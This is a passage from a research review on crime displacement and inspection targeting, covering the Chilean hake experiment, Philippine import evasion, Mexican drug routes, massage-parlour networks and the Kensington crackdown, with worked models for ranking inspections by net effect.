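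Hake sales could also have moved to the control markets. The researchers checked three groups of control markets: those within 10 kilometres of an inspected market, those with a vendor who knew an inspected vendor, and those that bought from the same fishing villages as an inspected market. Hake sales were lower in these groups than in other control markets, by 1.7, 7.1 and 7.7 points respectively. This points to diffusion of benefits, unlike the best estimate from Bogotá, but the standard errors are about 8 points, so moderate displacement remains possible. News of the inspections did reach nearby control markets, where about 4 percent of vendors hid or froze hake, compared with none in control markets farther away.

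Fishermen who supplied at least one inspected circuit were also 24 percentage points more likely to say they had earned less than in the previous September. This supports the view that the inspections reduced the trade rather than only causing sellers to hide it.

### Why more inspections can work less well

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain these results with a model of a vendor who decides each day whether to sell openly, sell covertly or stop.

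The vendor does not know how often inspectors will come, so she estimates it from experience. She starts with a belief worth $a + b$ days of experience, on $a$ of which inspectors came. After $n$ more days and $Y$ visits, her estimate of the chance of a visit is

$$p = \frac{a + Y}{a + b + n}.$$

Each visit also teaches her how inspectors work. Let $g$ be the chance that covert selling saves her from a fine when inspectors do come. It rises with the number of visits she has had, towards a ceiling below 1. If a day's hake sales earn her $v$, the fine is $F$ and covert selling costs her $c$ a day, then her expected gains are

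$$\text{openly: } v - Fp, \qquad \text{covertly: } v - Fp(1-g) - c, \qquad \text{stopping: } 0.$$

She picks the largest. An extra visit makes selling less attractive by raising $p$, but it also makes covert selling safer by raising $g$. Either effect can be larger.

This example uses settings from one of the researchers' simulations, converted to dollars, for a vendor with a lot to gain. She earns $15 a day from hake, covert selling costs her $1 a day and the fine is $180. At the start she expects a visit one day in 20, and she gives that belief as much weight as 40 days of experience. Her skill is close to zero for the first four visits, reaches 35 percent at the sixth and soon levels off at 70 percent. The example compares inspections every other day with inspections three days in ten.

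| Days so far | Every other day: her estimate and choice | Three days in ten: her estimate and choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5%, sells openly | 5%, sells openly |
| 10 | 14%, stops | 10%, stops |
| 20 | 20%, sells covertly | 13.3%, stops |
| 40 | 27.5%, stops | 17.5%, sells covertly |

On day 20, a vendor who has had ten visits expects fines of $36 a day if she sells openly. Selling covertly cuts that to about $11, so she still makes about $3 a day after paying the $1 it costs to sell that way. A vendor who has had only six visits expects lower fines for selling openly, $24 a day, but she is less skilled at covert selling and can cut them only to about $16. She therefore doesn't sell, and the agency that inspected less gets the better result.

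By day 40 the positions have reversed. The vendor whom inspectors visit more often is as skilled as she will ever be, and from then on each visit can only raise her estimate, until the expected fines outweigh the sales. The vendor with fewer visits has now learned the trick, and would go on selling covertly until about day 200. In the long run her skill is fixed, and she stops only if the true chance of a visit exceeds

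$$\frac{v-c}{F(1-g_{\max})},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the ceiling on her skill. Here that is 26 percent.

The Chilean ban lasted one month, so the experiment could have captured only the early part of this pattern. The timing of the reversal depends on how fast vendors learn, and the researchers chose that learning curve for their simulations. The operators of a parlour or gambling room that inspectors visit over several years may have long since stopped learning anything from extra visits.

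The long-run threshold also means that unpredictable inspections are not always best. Suppose an agency can make four visits every ten days and has two markets to cover. If it splits the visits evenly, each market has a 20 percent chance of a visit on any given day, which is below the threshold, and the vendor ends up selling in both. If it sends every visit to one market, she stops selling there. With six visits the even split is better, because a 30 percent chance deters her in both markets. An agency with very few inspectors might therefore do better in the long run by openly concentrating on one district, even though businesses in the other districts will notice that they are not being inspected.

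### Switching to another method

The Chilean vendors kept selling the same fish at the same stalls. But enforcement can push sellers onto another route if they have one, as it did with importers in the Philippines.

In the late 1980s the Philippine government paid private inspectors to check the value of goods before they left certain countries, because importers understated values to save on duty. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, and importers split their goods into small batches to qualify. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from the nine countries under inspection with imports from other countries. The share arriving in shipments of $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison countries. But the share going to export processing zones, where factories could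 import materials duty-free and without inspection, rose by 2.7 points.

Overall use of the observed ways of avoiding duty rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance. Yang estimates that the change brought in $24.6 million and cost $61.4 million in lost duties and inspection fees. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a factory could move into a zone and import its own materials there.

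The reason for switching is a difference in costs. Splitting shipments takes little setting up but adds packing and paperwork to every batch. A zone is expensive to get into, because an importer needs a licensed firm inside, but each later shipment is cheap. In a simple version of Yang's model, an importer who owes duties of $T$ and evades a share $s$ of them gains

$$Ts - ks^2 - S,$$

where $S$ is the set-up cost and $k$ reflects the cost of evading more. The best share is $T/2k$. Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that splitting has $k = 100$ and no set-up cost, and that the zone has $k = 62.5$ and a set-up cost of 20. An importer who owes 100 gains 25 by splitting and 20 through the zone, so he splits and evades half his duties. If enforcement doubles $k$ for splitting, his gain there falls to 12.5. He moves to the zone, where he evades 80 percent. An importer who owes only 50 cannot recover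 the set-up cost, so he goes on splitting and his evasion halves.

Enforcement in this example deters small importers but pushes large ones into worse evasion. This is consistent with the data, since the shift to the zones was greater for goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. The wider record of preshipment inspection is better, however. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) found that countries adopting such programmes later had large rises in import duty collections, while their other tax revenue grew no faster than before. The Philippines lost revenue because it closed one gap while another remained open.

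In Mexico, cartels switched to a different crime. They had been stealing petrol and diesel on a huge scale from the pipelines of Pemex, the state oil company. From December 2018 to April 2019 the government closed the worst-hit stretches, moved the fuel by truck and sent in soldiers. Thefts fell, but by 2023 they were back to 80 percent of their 2018 peak. *Explosive Diversification* (De Haro Lopez and Katovich, 2025) reports that the cartels had meanwhile started tapping gas pipelines. Municipalities with gas pipelines had averaged one illegal gas tap every four years, and by 2022 they had nearly four more a year. Their homicide rate rose by 19 percent relative to municipalities with no pipeline.

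Gas theft increased in places that had an oil pipeline or bordered on one, and the cartels that moved in were mainly those with experience of fuel theft. Stealing gas is more dangerous and requires inside contacts, which these cartels already had. After an earlier crackdown on drug trafficking, newer cartels rather than the established traffickers had taken up fuel theft, because the traffickers' skills and territory were of little use for it. By the same logic, a cannabis seller would probably switch to another product that suits their shop and regular customers.

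The Mexican authorities would not release the locations of their operations, so De Haro Lopez and Katovich had to treat every municipality with a pipeline as affected. They regard their results for the oil-pipeline areas as only descriptive, because theft and killings were already rising there. The number of recorded gas taps also depends on how hard Pemex looks for them. But gas accidents rose from an average of 36 a year between 2003 and 2017 to 275 in 2019, so the increase in taps was probably real.

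Sellers who advertise online can switch even more easily. In March 2018 the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its personals section, and two weeks later the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the largest American site for sex advertisements. In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher compared cities that had relied heavily on the two sites with cities that had used them less. For each advertisement lost, other sites gained about 0.4 on average over the following months, and 0.73 by the seventh month. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction.

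Zeng and colleagues detected no effect on prostitution arrests, rapes, reports of sex trafficking or murders of women. They attribute this to how little effort it took advertisers and customers to move to other sites, which were easy to find and looked much the same. This explains the advertisements well, but it is less certain that it explains the crime results, since arrests partly measure police work and trafficking reports are few. Zeng and colleagues call the null results precise, but a rough calculation from their standard errors gives a range for the effect on trafficking reports from a fall of a third to a rise of more than a quarter.

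One suggested remedy is to have internet providers block many sites at once, including those abroad. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fighting Crime Online* that American courts could safely order this. Site blocking has moved some users from pirated films to legal ones, but whether it would reduce trafficking is unknown.

### What a ranked list teaches

When an agency inspects businesses in order of risk score, owners can learn the pattern without seeing the list. The Chilean vendors knew nothing about the lottery, but they noticed when inspectors came, and some heard about the visits from others.

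Scores also tend to be stable. In the phone-location model, most of the weight falls on features that stay the same for each business all year, so mostly the same parlours would top the list each time. An agency that works down the list would keep returning to those parlours and seldom reach the rest. Owners at the top would learn how inspections work from repeated visits, and owners lower down would learn not to expect one. The Chilean experiment did not test this directly, because it varied the days and markets, and inspectors searched every fish stall they found there. But the same reasoning applies, and parlour owners could anticipate inspections more easily than fish vendors if the same few addresses came up every time.

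Retraining the model on inspection results could make matters worse. Chilean inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11 percent of the stalls they searched, about a third of the rate mystery shoppers found. A model that learned from the inspectors' log would treat many successful evaders as lawful and lower their scores. Over time, it would learn to identify the owners who are bad at hiding. Models that rely on advertisements have a related weakness, because sellers can change sites within weeks, as they did in 2018.

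An agency can cheaply make its inspections harder to avoid by varying the day and hour of its visits, even if it keeps the same ranking. The Chilean results support this step more strongly than any other.

### Signals that are costly to fake

People who build detection models can reply that some signals are too expensive to fake, as Shomali and colleagues argue about phone-location data. The hake model supports them up to a point. Covert selling is worthwhile only if

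$$g > \frac{c}{v},$$

that is, if the chance of escaping a fine exceeds the cost of hiding as a share of the day's earnings. The vendor who pays $1 to protect $15 needs to escape only 7 percent of the time. If hiding cost her $11, she would have to escape 73 percent of the time, and her skill never gets above 70. She would never hide, and extra inspections could only deter her.

A parlour that had to turn away its evening customers to look lawful might be in that position. But the Chilean vendors also lost business by hiding and freezing their hake, because passing customers couldn't see it and buyers prefer it fresh. They did it anyway because the sales were worth more. Whether a business fakes compliance depends on how the cost compares with the profit, and the profit from commercial sex can be high. In the Philippines, the importers with the most duty at stake were the most likely to switch,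 which suggests that an expensive signal may discourage an owner with one struggling parlour but only inconvenience a chain.

An owner may also avoid the signal without faking anything. Importers who moved to the export zones did not need to disguise their small shipments better. Phone-location data cover registered business premises, so a parlour that moves from a storefront to private flats no longer appears in them.

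An agency could test how hard a signal is to fake. It could inspect a random selection of high-scoring parlours, compare their later scores with those of the parlours it left alone, and send undercover visitors to both groups. If the inspected parlours had lower scores but the visitors found as much commercial sex there as in the others, owners had found a practical way to look lawful.

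## Tracing effects through owners, workers and routes

Distance is a poor guide to displacement when an operator already has another site, staff to send there and a phone number that customers know, as the Passaic spas seem to have had. An evaluator who can map the network these ties create between businesses has a better idea of where to look for displacement.

### What ties businesses together

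Some illicit massage businesses belong to chains. The Washington Examiner's *The massage parlors hiding a multimillion-dollar trafficking industry* describes a married couple who ran parlours across New Jersey and New York for nearly a decade before pleading guilty. Fox News' *Robert Kraft arrest casts uncomfortable spotlight* quotes the anti-trafficking group Polaris as finding that the average illicit massage business connects to at least one other, as well as to ordinary businesses such as nail salons and restaurants. An average of one tie could mean that most parlours have one partner, or that most have none and a few belong to large chains, and closing one parlour would have very different effects in the two cases.

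Ownership is only one kind of tie, and each kind can carry something different after a closure.

| Tie | Where it shows up | What may pass along it | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Company and licence filings, bank accounts | Money for a new lease | Borrowed names hide it |
| Worker | Licence files, reviews that name staff | Staff who move to a sister parlour | Two people with one alias look like the same person |
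| Phone number | Advertisements, online listings | Customers' calls | It disappears when the operator changes numbers |
| Customer | Reviews | Regulars who already know another parlour | Most customers never write a review |
| Supplier | Seized accounts, delivery records | A shortage of stock or staff | Lawful wholesalers serve everyone |
| Landlord | Property records | A lease for the next operator | Large landlords have many unrelated tenants |

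The same tie can also have opposite effects. If police close one parlour in a chain, the others may gain its customers, but if police also seize the owner's bank account, they may be unable to pay their rent. An evaluator should therefore record the kind of tie between two businesses, not only that they are connected.

### Building the network from records

De Vries (2022), in *A Network Approach to Examine Neighborhood Interdependence*, mapped customer ties among 454 illicit massage businesses in Houston, Texas, using 3,426 reviews that 1,294 customers had posted on a site for sex buyers between 2015 and 2017. She kept the 634 customers who had reviewed more than one business and drew an arrow from one business to another whenever a customer reviewed the second after the first. She then grouped the businesses by census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area used for official statistics, and counted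 the arrows between tracts.

Of 1,800 distinct directed ties between parlours, 98.8 percent crossed a tract border. The parlours were spread over 193 tracts, with little more than two in each, so crossing a border did not necessarily mean travelling far. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a customer choosing his next parlour at random would cross a border about 99.3 percent of the time. Customers preferred parlours close to ones they had already visited. In de Vries's full statistical model, the odds of a tie fell by about 14 percent with each doubling of the distance between two tracts. The ties were also concentrated, with the average tract receiving customers from eight or nine others and the busiest from 47.

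De Vries infers that shutting parlours in one area may have little effect if buyers are willing to go elsewhere. Many reviewers in her network already knew somewhere else to go, which makes this more plausible. But she did not study any closures, and men who write reviews probably try more parlours than other buyers do. Her earlier dissertation, *Crime, Place, and Networks in the Age of the Internet* (de Vries, 2020), compared monthly counts of new illicit massage businesses in tracts with and without police enforcement. She concluded that parlours' flexibility about location limits what policing can achieve. Because the dissertation compared places, it could not show which owners had moved.

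In *GRIME*, Leader, White and colleagues looked for ownership ties on behalf of an anti-trafficking nonprofit by joining Colorado's company register to reviews on Yelp and Rubmaps. The network had more than two million people, businesses and addresses, and seven million ties. The register data did not name owners, so the researchers used the filing agent, who submits a company's paperwork. One agent, for example, had filed for both a parlour listed on Rubmaps and an unlisted spa nearby. That is a sensible lead for an investigator, but the same search also tied a massage business to a limousine company.

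Names taken from reviews were even less reliable. Two parlours in one postal area had masseuses with the same common first name, who may or may not have been the same person. The software also recorded "Yelp" as a masseuse's name. Leader and colleagues warn that traffickers sometimes put victims' names on business paperwork, so a person who appears to run several parlours may be a victim whom the police should protect.

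A network has so many possible pairs that even rare coincidences can create many false ties. A state with 500 parlours has 124,750 possible pairs. If one unrelated pair in 500 shares a name or an agent by coincidence, that makes about 250 false ties. If real chains account for 100 ties, most of the ties in the network are false. Requiring two independent kinds of evidence would remove nearly all the coincidences, but also the real ties that left only one kind. Some evidence is also more reliable. Kejriwal and Gu (2020) linked accounts that had posted sex advertisements on Backpage by shared phone numbers and internet addresses, which should coincide by chance far less often than first names do.

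Missing ties are probably the bigger problem for ownership. Polaris reported in *Corporate Secrecy Fuels Human Trafficking in United States* (2018) that only about 6,000 of more than 9,000 illicit parlours had business records, and that 21 percent of those records named the owner, so owners were named for about 14 percent of all the parlours. If owners decided separately for each parlour whether to give their names, the records would reveal the shared owner for only about one in fifty pairs of parlours that had one. The true share is probably higher, since an owner who signs for one parlour may well sign for another, but it is still likely to be small.

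Polaris wanted a law requiring companies to tell the government who really owned them. Congress later passed one, but the U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that American companies would no longer have to report and that the Treasury would delete the information Americans had already supplied. American investigators will therefore have to keep reconstructing ownership from leases, bank records and phone numbers. They will have to do this repeatedly because parlours often change their registration and their owners on paper to avoid detection, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Illicit Massage Parlor Red Flags*.

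### Measuring exposure along ties

Once the ties are mapped, an evaluator can replace distance with exposure, a measure of how closely each business is tied to the ones that police targeted. Let $T_j$ equal 1 if police targeted business $j$ and 0 if they did not. Let $A_{ij}$ equal 1 if businesses $i$ and $j$ were tied before the crackdown. The exposure of business $i$ is then

$$E_i = \sum_j A_{ij} T_j ,$$

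the number of its partners that police targeted. The ties must date from before the crackdown, because owners may cut old ties or form new ones in response to it.

Comparing exposed with unexposed businesses is still misleading if well-connected businesses differ from the rest. Suppose a city chooses which suspected parlours to inspect by lottery, giving each a 50% chance. Among the parlours it does not inspect, 80 have one partner in the lottery and 80 have three. Those with one partner average 40 customers a week, and those with three average 80. The inspections have no effect on any of these 160 parlours.

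| Partners in the lottery | Exposed parlours | Unexposed parlours | Weekly customers at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Three | 70 | 10 | 80 |

A parlour with three partners has a seven in eight chance that inspectors will visit at least one of them, so most of the busy parlours are exposed. Exposed parlours average about 65 customers a week and unexposed ones 48. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the inspections sent 17 customers a week to each exposed parlour, when they sent none. Comparing parlours with the same number of partners gives the correct estimate of zero. Weighting each parlour by the inverse of its chance of exposure, as Blattman and colleagues did for streets in Bogotá, also corrects the error.

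Even a perfect lottery can't correct errors in the recorded network, so a finding of no displacement along its ties is only as reliable as the record of those ties. Suppose closing a parlour sends ten customers a week to each of its partners, but 40 percent of the parlours listed as exposed have no real tie to a closed parlour, and 30 percent of those listed as unexposed do have one. The "exposed" group then gains an average of six customers a week and the "unexposed" group three. The evaluator measures a difference of three instead of ten, and may well report no significant displacement.

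### Elections and drug routes in Mexico

The best evidence on displacement through a network comes from drug smuggling. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) used election results as a substitute for random assignment, and used the road network rather than business records to predict smuggling routes.

Felipe Calderón became president of Mexico in December 2006 and made fighting organised crime the centre of his government. Local politics affected where the crackdown was most intense. Mayors appoint the municipal police chief, and mayors from Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) were more likely than others to ask for federal help. Towns that elect PAN mayors by a wide margin differ from other towns in many ways, so Dell compared municipalities that the PAN barely won between 2007 and 2010 with those it barely lost. This is a regression discontinuity design, which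 compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Before the elections, the two groups did not differ systematically, including in their trends in violence.

After close mayoral elections, municipalities with a new PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 people than those with a mayor from another party. Drug violence rose to 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN narrowly won and about doubled where it narrowly lost. More than 85 percent of this violence was traffickers killing each other, and the increases were largest in the places most valuable to them. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the gangs in control and encouraged rivals to try to take their territory. A crackdown can therefore weaken one gang and still greatly increase violence.

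Dell then asked where the drugs went. She represented Mexico's roads as a network and assumed that traffickers take the cheapest route from the places that grow or make drugs to the American border. In the simplest version, the cost of a route $p$ is the sum of the lengths $\ell_e$ of its road segments,

$$\text{cost}(p) = \sum_{e \in p} \ell_e ,$$

and a narrow PAN victory makes a municipality impassable. Imagine a route of 500 kilometres through town A, one of 560 through town B and one of 700 through town C. Traffickers use A. If the PAN narrowly wins in A, the model moves them to B, and if it then wins in B as well, to C.

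The election in A thus gives B a drug route for reasons unrelated to B's own crime or policing. Mexican states hold municipal elections at different times, so towns gained and lost predicted routes in different months. Dell could compare the same town in months with and without a predicted route, while allowing for changes in the rest of its state.

When a municipality acquired a predicted route, the value of the drugs seized there rose by 18 percent, and the chance of at least one drug-related homicide in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. These spillovers were usually much smaller than the direct effects, but they affected places that had not chosen a crackdown.

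An earlier version of the study, Dell (2012), found no detectable average rise in violence in the municipalities bordering those where the PAN had narrowly won. When Dell separated the neighbours, she found a large rise in those on the predicted detour and none in the others. The usual comparison of neighbouring areas had hidden the displacement because it averaged a few affected towns with many unaffected ones.

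Dell tested the route model with routes that avoided towns where the PAN had narrowly lost, and these did not predict seizures. She also assigned the victories to random towns 1,000 times, and the real estimate was far above those from the random assignments. Cocaine seizures did not rise along the new routes, which suggests that the increase in other drug seizures there was not just due to police searching harder. Cocaine enters Mexico in different places from those where traffickers produce other drugs, so it should travel by different routes, but harder searching would have raised cocaine seizures too.

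The evidence that killings spread over long distances is weaker. When Dell left out towns bordering a narrow PAN victory, the rise in seizures remained significant, but the rise in homicides was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The predicted routes also explain only a tiny part of the monthly variation in seizures. The model is good evidence that drugs move, on average, to the next cheapest route, but it would not help police much to predict next month's seizures in a particular town.

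Dell could not estimate what share of the drugs took another route and what share never reached the border, because that would have required assumptions about drug production and seizure rates that she thought might be untenable. She considers it unlikely that the crackdown caused a large, lasting fall in drug use.

The 2012 version also used the model to examine where the government should send its limited forces, and discussed how to account for the violence that might result. The published article omits this section. The three invented towns show why routes matter for the decision. Blocking A adds 60 kilometres to the journey, blocking B alone adds nothing because nobody uses it, and blocking both adds 200. A government that ranked towns by the drugs passing through would choose A and might never consider B. In Dell's richer model, which allows for crowding, traffickers faced their main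 bottleneck at the American border crossings, where they had few alternatives. But a bottleneck is also valuable to whoever controls it, so a crackdown there might provoke more killing.

Dell notes that diversion probably matters less for crimes that can happen only in a particular place. Massage parlours are partly tied to place, because an owner needs a room but not a particular one. The equivalent of a trafficker's next cheapest route would be the partner parlour that staff and customers could reach most easily. An evaluator could write down which parlour that is before the crackdown, then compare it with the owner's others afterwards.

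### Breaking up a network in a computer

Police often hope to break up a network by removing the right people, rather than just divert it. Researchers can't easily test this on real networks, so they draw a network from police or court records, simulate removing some of the people and measure what is left.

The usual targets are people with many ties, or people who link groups that would otherwise be separate. A person's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people that run through them. If two groups of five people are connected only through a broker, the broker has the highest betweenness, and removing him cuts the largest connected group from eleven people to five.

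*Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (Cavallaro, Ficara and colleagues, 2020) used court papers to map a Sicilian Mafia organisation as two networks, one of phone calls and one of meetings. Removing the 5 percent of members with the highest betweenness shrank the largest connected group by up to 70 percent. That is a large effect for a few arrests, but it assumes that the remaining members do not respond.

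In the example of the two groups, a single phone call between the groups would reconnect all ten people. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, therefore let a simulated Dutch network recover after each attack, and found that it could end up stronger than before. A person's position in the network is also a poor guide to how hard they are to replace. Another manager can take over a parlour quite easily, but the chain may have only one person who can recruit licensed therapists willing to lend their names.

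Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) combined both ideas in *The Paradox of Intervention*. They used Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, in which people had between one and nine roles, such as trader or electrician. In their simulation, each person decides whether to stay in crime and whom to deal with. Partners with different roles raise a person's payoff, while crime and contacts lower it. Once the network had settled, they simulated interventions on up to 20 people. An arrest cut a person off from everyone else, an informant stopped offending but kept his contacts, and a reintegration programme gave a person more connections.

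Many of the networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people with high betweenness reduced crime more than other kinds of arrest, but the reduction faded as people found new partners. Arresting people by role sometimes reduced crime and sometimes increased it. In some runs, crime increased while the number of ties fell, so the network would have looked to police as if it were shrinking. The researchers call this "criminal opacity amplification".

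These results describe how a network could respond, and they depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. People who leave crime in the model tend to form ties with about half of everyone else, so the network becomes denser whenever crime falls, which is implausible for real people. The researchers acknowledge that they treated all relationships as equal and two-way, although a boss and a courier do not influence each other equally. They also adjusted the model to match the network police had observed, which leaves out whatever police had missed. Their account of informants is also unclear, because it describes recruiting the best-connected people as among the most effective strategies in one sentence and random recruitment as the most effective in another.

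Van Elteren and colleagues cite Operation Venetic as a real example of recovery. British, French and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in the operation in 2020. Months later, Dutch authorities were still reporting huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon returned to record levels. This suggests that the trade survived, though seizures also depend on how hard customs officers look.

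A chart in which an arrest splits a network in two is weak evidence of disruption. Ties missing from the chart may still exist, and people may form new ones. Storefronts may also be able to operate without each other. If police remove the owner of ten parlours and each manager carries on alone, the network has split into ten parts, but customers can still buy sex at all ten addresses. An evaluator would learn more by counting open parlours and advertisements and checking prices a year later.

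### When removing the largest operators worked

*Identifying the General Equilibrium Effects of Narcotics Enforcement* (Porreca, 2024), a Bocconi University working paper, reports the opposite of displacement. It examines a crackdown in Kensington, a Philadelphia neighbourhood that Porreca describes as arguably America's largest illegal drug market. In August 2018 the Pennsylvania attorney general and the Philadelphia police began adding officers to an area of about three square kilometres. They also built cases against the biggest dealers and arrested around 115 people in seven major sweeps.

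Porreca measured demand with phone-location data from Safegraph, assuming that fewer drug buyers would mean fewer visitors overall. He compared monthly visits to the target area with visits to the rest of the metropolitan area, before and after August 2018. He did the same for five other places with known street drug markets, including Camden, New Jersey, and Wilmington, Delaware.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
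|---|---|
| Visits to the target area | −30% |
| Visits to the other drug markets | −21% |
| Visitors from Kensington to the other markets | −7% |
| Visitors from the other markets to Kensington | −9% |
| Overdose deaths in the metropolitan area | −20% |

Visits to the other markets did not rise, as they should have if buyers had simply gone elsewhere. Porreca's explanation is that dealers in those markets bought their drugs in Kensington, so removing its largest operators left the whole region short. Travel between Kensington and the other markets fell in both directions, which is consistent with that explanation. In the counties outside Philadelphia, where police had done nothing extra, overdose deaths fell by nearly 27 percent. Pharmacies in the region also dispensed more buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, which suggests that some users tried to quit.

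Porreca supports the explanation with a model of two drug markets at opposite ends of a city. Let $\Delta c_K$ be the rise in dealers' costs in Kensington and $\Delta c_S$ the rise in the other market. The change in customers at the other market is proportional to

$$\Delta c_K - \Delta c_S .$$

If a crackdown adds $2 to the cost of each sale in Kensington and another drug market has separate suppliers, that market's costs don't change and customers move there. If the other market buys its drugs in Kensington and its costs rise by $3, it loses customers.

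The model cannot produce Porreca's main result, however. In the model, every user who knows of a market buys in one of the two, so the total number of customers is fixed and any that the other market loses must go to Kensington. Porreca found a fall in both places, so some users must have quit or bought less, which the model does not allow for. The idea of a shared supply may still be right, but the model adds little support to it.

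The data also raise doubts. The phone records begin in January 2018, so they cover only seven months before the crackdown, and those months are noisy. Visits fell sooner in the other markets than in Kensington, which is odd if the shortage began in Kensington. Visits might also have fallen because of something else that affected poor city neighbourhoods throughout the region. Porreca's random placebo groups show that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but they do not address that possibility. Comparing the drug markets with similar neighbourhoods without drug markets would be a better test.

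The estimate for overdose deaths compares eleven counties around Philadelphia with other US metropolitan counties. All eleven are in one region that had one crackdown, so they provide much less evidence than eleven separate experiments would. Porreca found no difference in earlier trends between the region and metropolitan counties in general, but the region was already improving before August 2018 relative to the counties with the most overdose deaths. He acknowledges that this exaggerates the effect, and says that the crackdown at least accelerated the decline. It may have, but seven months is a short time to establish a trend, and we cannot tell from the deaths alone how much of the later fall the arrests caused.

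Other research that Porreca cites found that overdose deaths rose near drug seizures, probably because users who lose their regular dealer buy from strangers. He argues that his result differs because the Kensington sweeps removed people higher in the supply chain. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier research covers the streets around a seizure in the weeks that follow, while Porreca's result covers a whole region over several years.

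The traffickers Dell studied had another road, and their customers could still buy. The smaller markets Porreca studied had no other source as good as Kensington, if he is right about their supply. Whether removing one part of a network does lasting damage depends largely on how easily the rest of the network can replace it. In the massage trade, the hardest part to replace could be a recruiter who supplies workers to many parlours or a bookkeeper who handles their money, and is unlikely to be a particular storefront. The Human Trafficking Institute describes workers who spend years moving between parlours in different cities and states, and someone has to arrange those moves.

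Police could test whether arresting such a person had any effect by comparing parlours that depended on the person with similar parlours that did not. They would need to list both groups before the arrest. If the dependent parlours closed or advertised less over the next year while the others carried on, the arrest probably disrupted the trade. If both groups carried on, someone had taken over the job. The bank account with 151 signature cards that an officer described to de Vries and Farrell could have supplied much of the list of dependent parlours before anyone was arrested.

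## Choosing which businesses to inspect

Estimates of displacement and maps of ownership help an inspector only if they change which businesses she inspects. Inspection lists usually rank businesses by their chance of being illicit, which maximises the number of illicit businesses found, as in the formula that Shomali and colleagues use. An agency that wants to reduce unlawful trade should instead rank businesses by how much of it each inspection is likely to remove.

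### Adding up net effects

Assume that inspectors shut every illicit business they visit. For business $i$, let $p_i$ be the chance that it is illicit and $d_i$ the share of its trade that would carry on elsewhere after a closure. Let $s_i$ be the average number of other illicit businesses that would close as a result. The expected net effect of inspecting it, counted in illicit businesses removed, is

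$$v_i = p_i\,(1 - d_i + s_i).$$

The agency then solves the same budget problem as before, with $v_i$ in place of the chance of being illicit:

$$\max \sum_i v_i X_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i X_i \le B .$$

In a hypothetical city, the agency suspects that three parlours, A, B and C, are illicit, but it can inspect only two. Parlour A belongs to a chain. The owner of C pays the rent at two other illicit parlours, and each of those two has a 40 percent chance of closing if C is illicit and inspectors shut it down.

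| Parlour | Chance illicit | Trade displaced | Linked closures | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 80% | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 20% | 0 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| C | 0.5 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.90 |

If the agency ranks businesses by risk, it inspects A and B, which reduces the number of illicit businesses by 0.66 on average. If it ranks them by net effect, it inspects C and B, and the average reduction is 1.38. But it then finds only 1.1 illicit businesses on average instead of 1.5, so it would seem to have done worse by the usual count of illicit businesses found.

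Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) describes a similar problem in American tax audits. The tax authority gives a lot of weight to how easily it can prove wrongdoing, so it audits many people on low incomes, who owe little. If it audited ten people earning over $10 million, it might find nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth.

Adding up the net effects is correct only if the chosen businesses do not affect one another. If B were one of the two parlours that depend on C, the sum would sometimes count its closure twice, and the true total for C and B would be about 1.2. The sum can also be too low. When one person owns two parlours, closing either may achieve little because its customers go to the other, but closing both on the same day might end most of the trade. Similarly, on the smuggling routes Dell studied, blocking a town on the detour mattered only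 once the main route was blocked.

The agency should therefore compare whole sets of inspections, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten businesses from 100. A practical shortcut is to pick the best business, recalculate the value of inspecting each of the others as if that one had shut, and pick again. This misses parlours that are worth closing only together, so the agency should enter a known chain as a single item with a combined cost.

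### When the displacement figures are wrong

Suppose the agency has misjudged the three parlours, and in fact only 40 percent of A's trade would move, a fifth of C's trade would move, and C's linked parlours would carry on without it. The net effects are then 0.54 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.40 for C, so ranking the parlours by risk gives the correct order.

The agency loses little by this mistake, since inspecting C and B removes 0.88 illicit businesses, against 1.02 for A and B. If the original figures are right, inspecting C and B removes 0.72 more than inspecting A and B. If these were the only two possibilities, ranking by net effect would be the better choice as long as the original figures had more than about a one in six chance of being right. However, this result depends on C's large spillover, and spillovers are usually the hardest part to estimate.

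Estimates for single businesses will also be much noisier than averages, and ranking makes the noise worse, because the businesses at the top of the list tend to be those whose effects the agency has overestimated. The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when it is less reliable. Suppose true displacement varies between parlours with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while each estimate has a standard error of 40 points. An estimate then deserves a weight of

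$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.2 ,$$

and the average gets the other 0.8. If average displacement is 40 percent, A's 80 percent becomes 48 and B's 20 percent becomes 36. Their net effects become 0.47 and 0.38, which puts A back ahead of B. An agency that knows almost nothing about displacement will therefore end up ranking by risk, except where it has good evidence of links.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

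No agency seems to have tested this rule on illicit businesses. The closest evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year.

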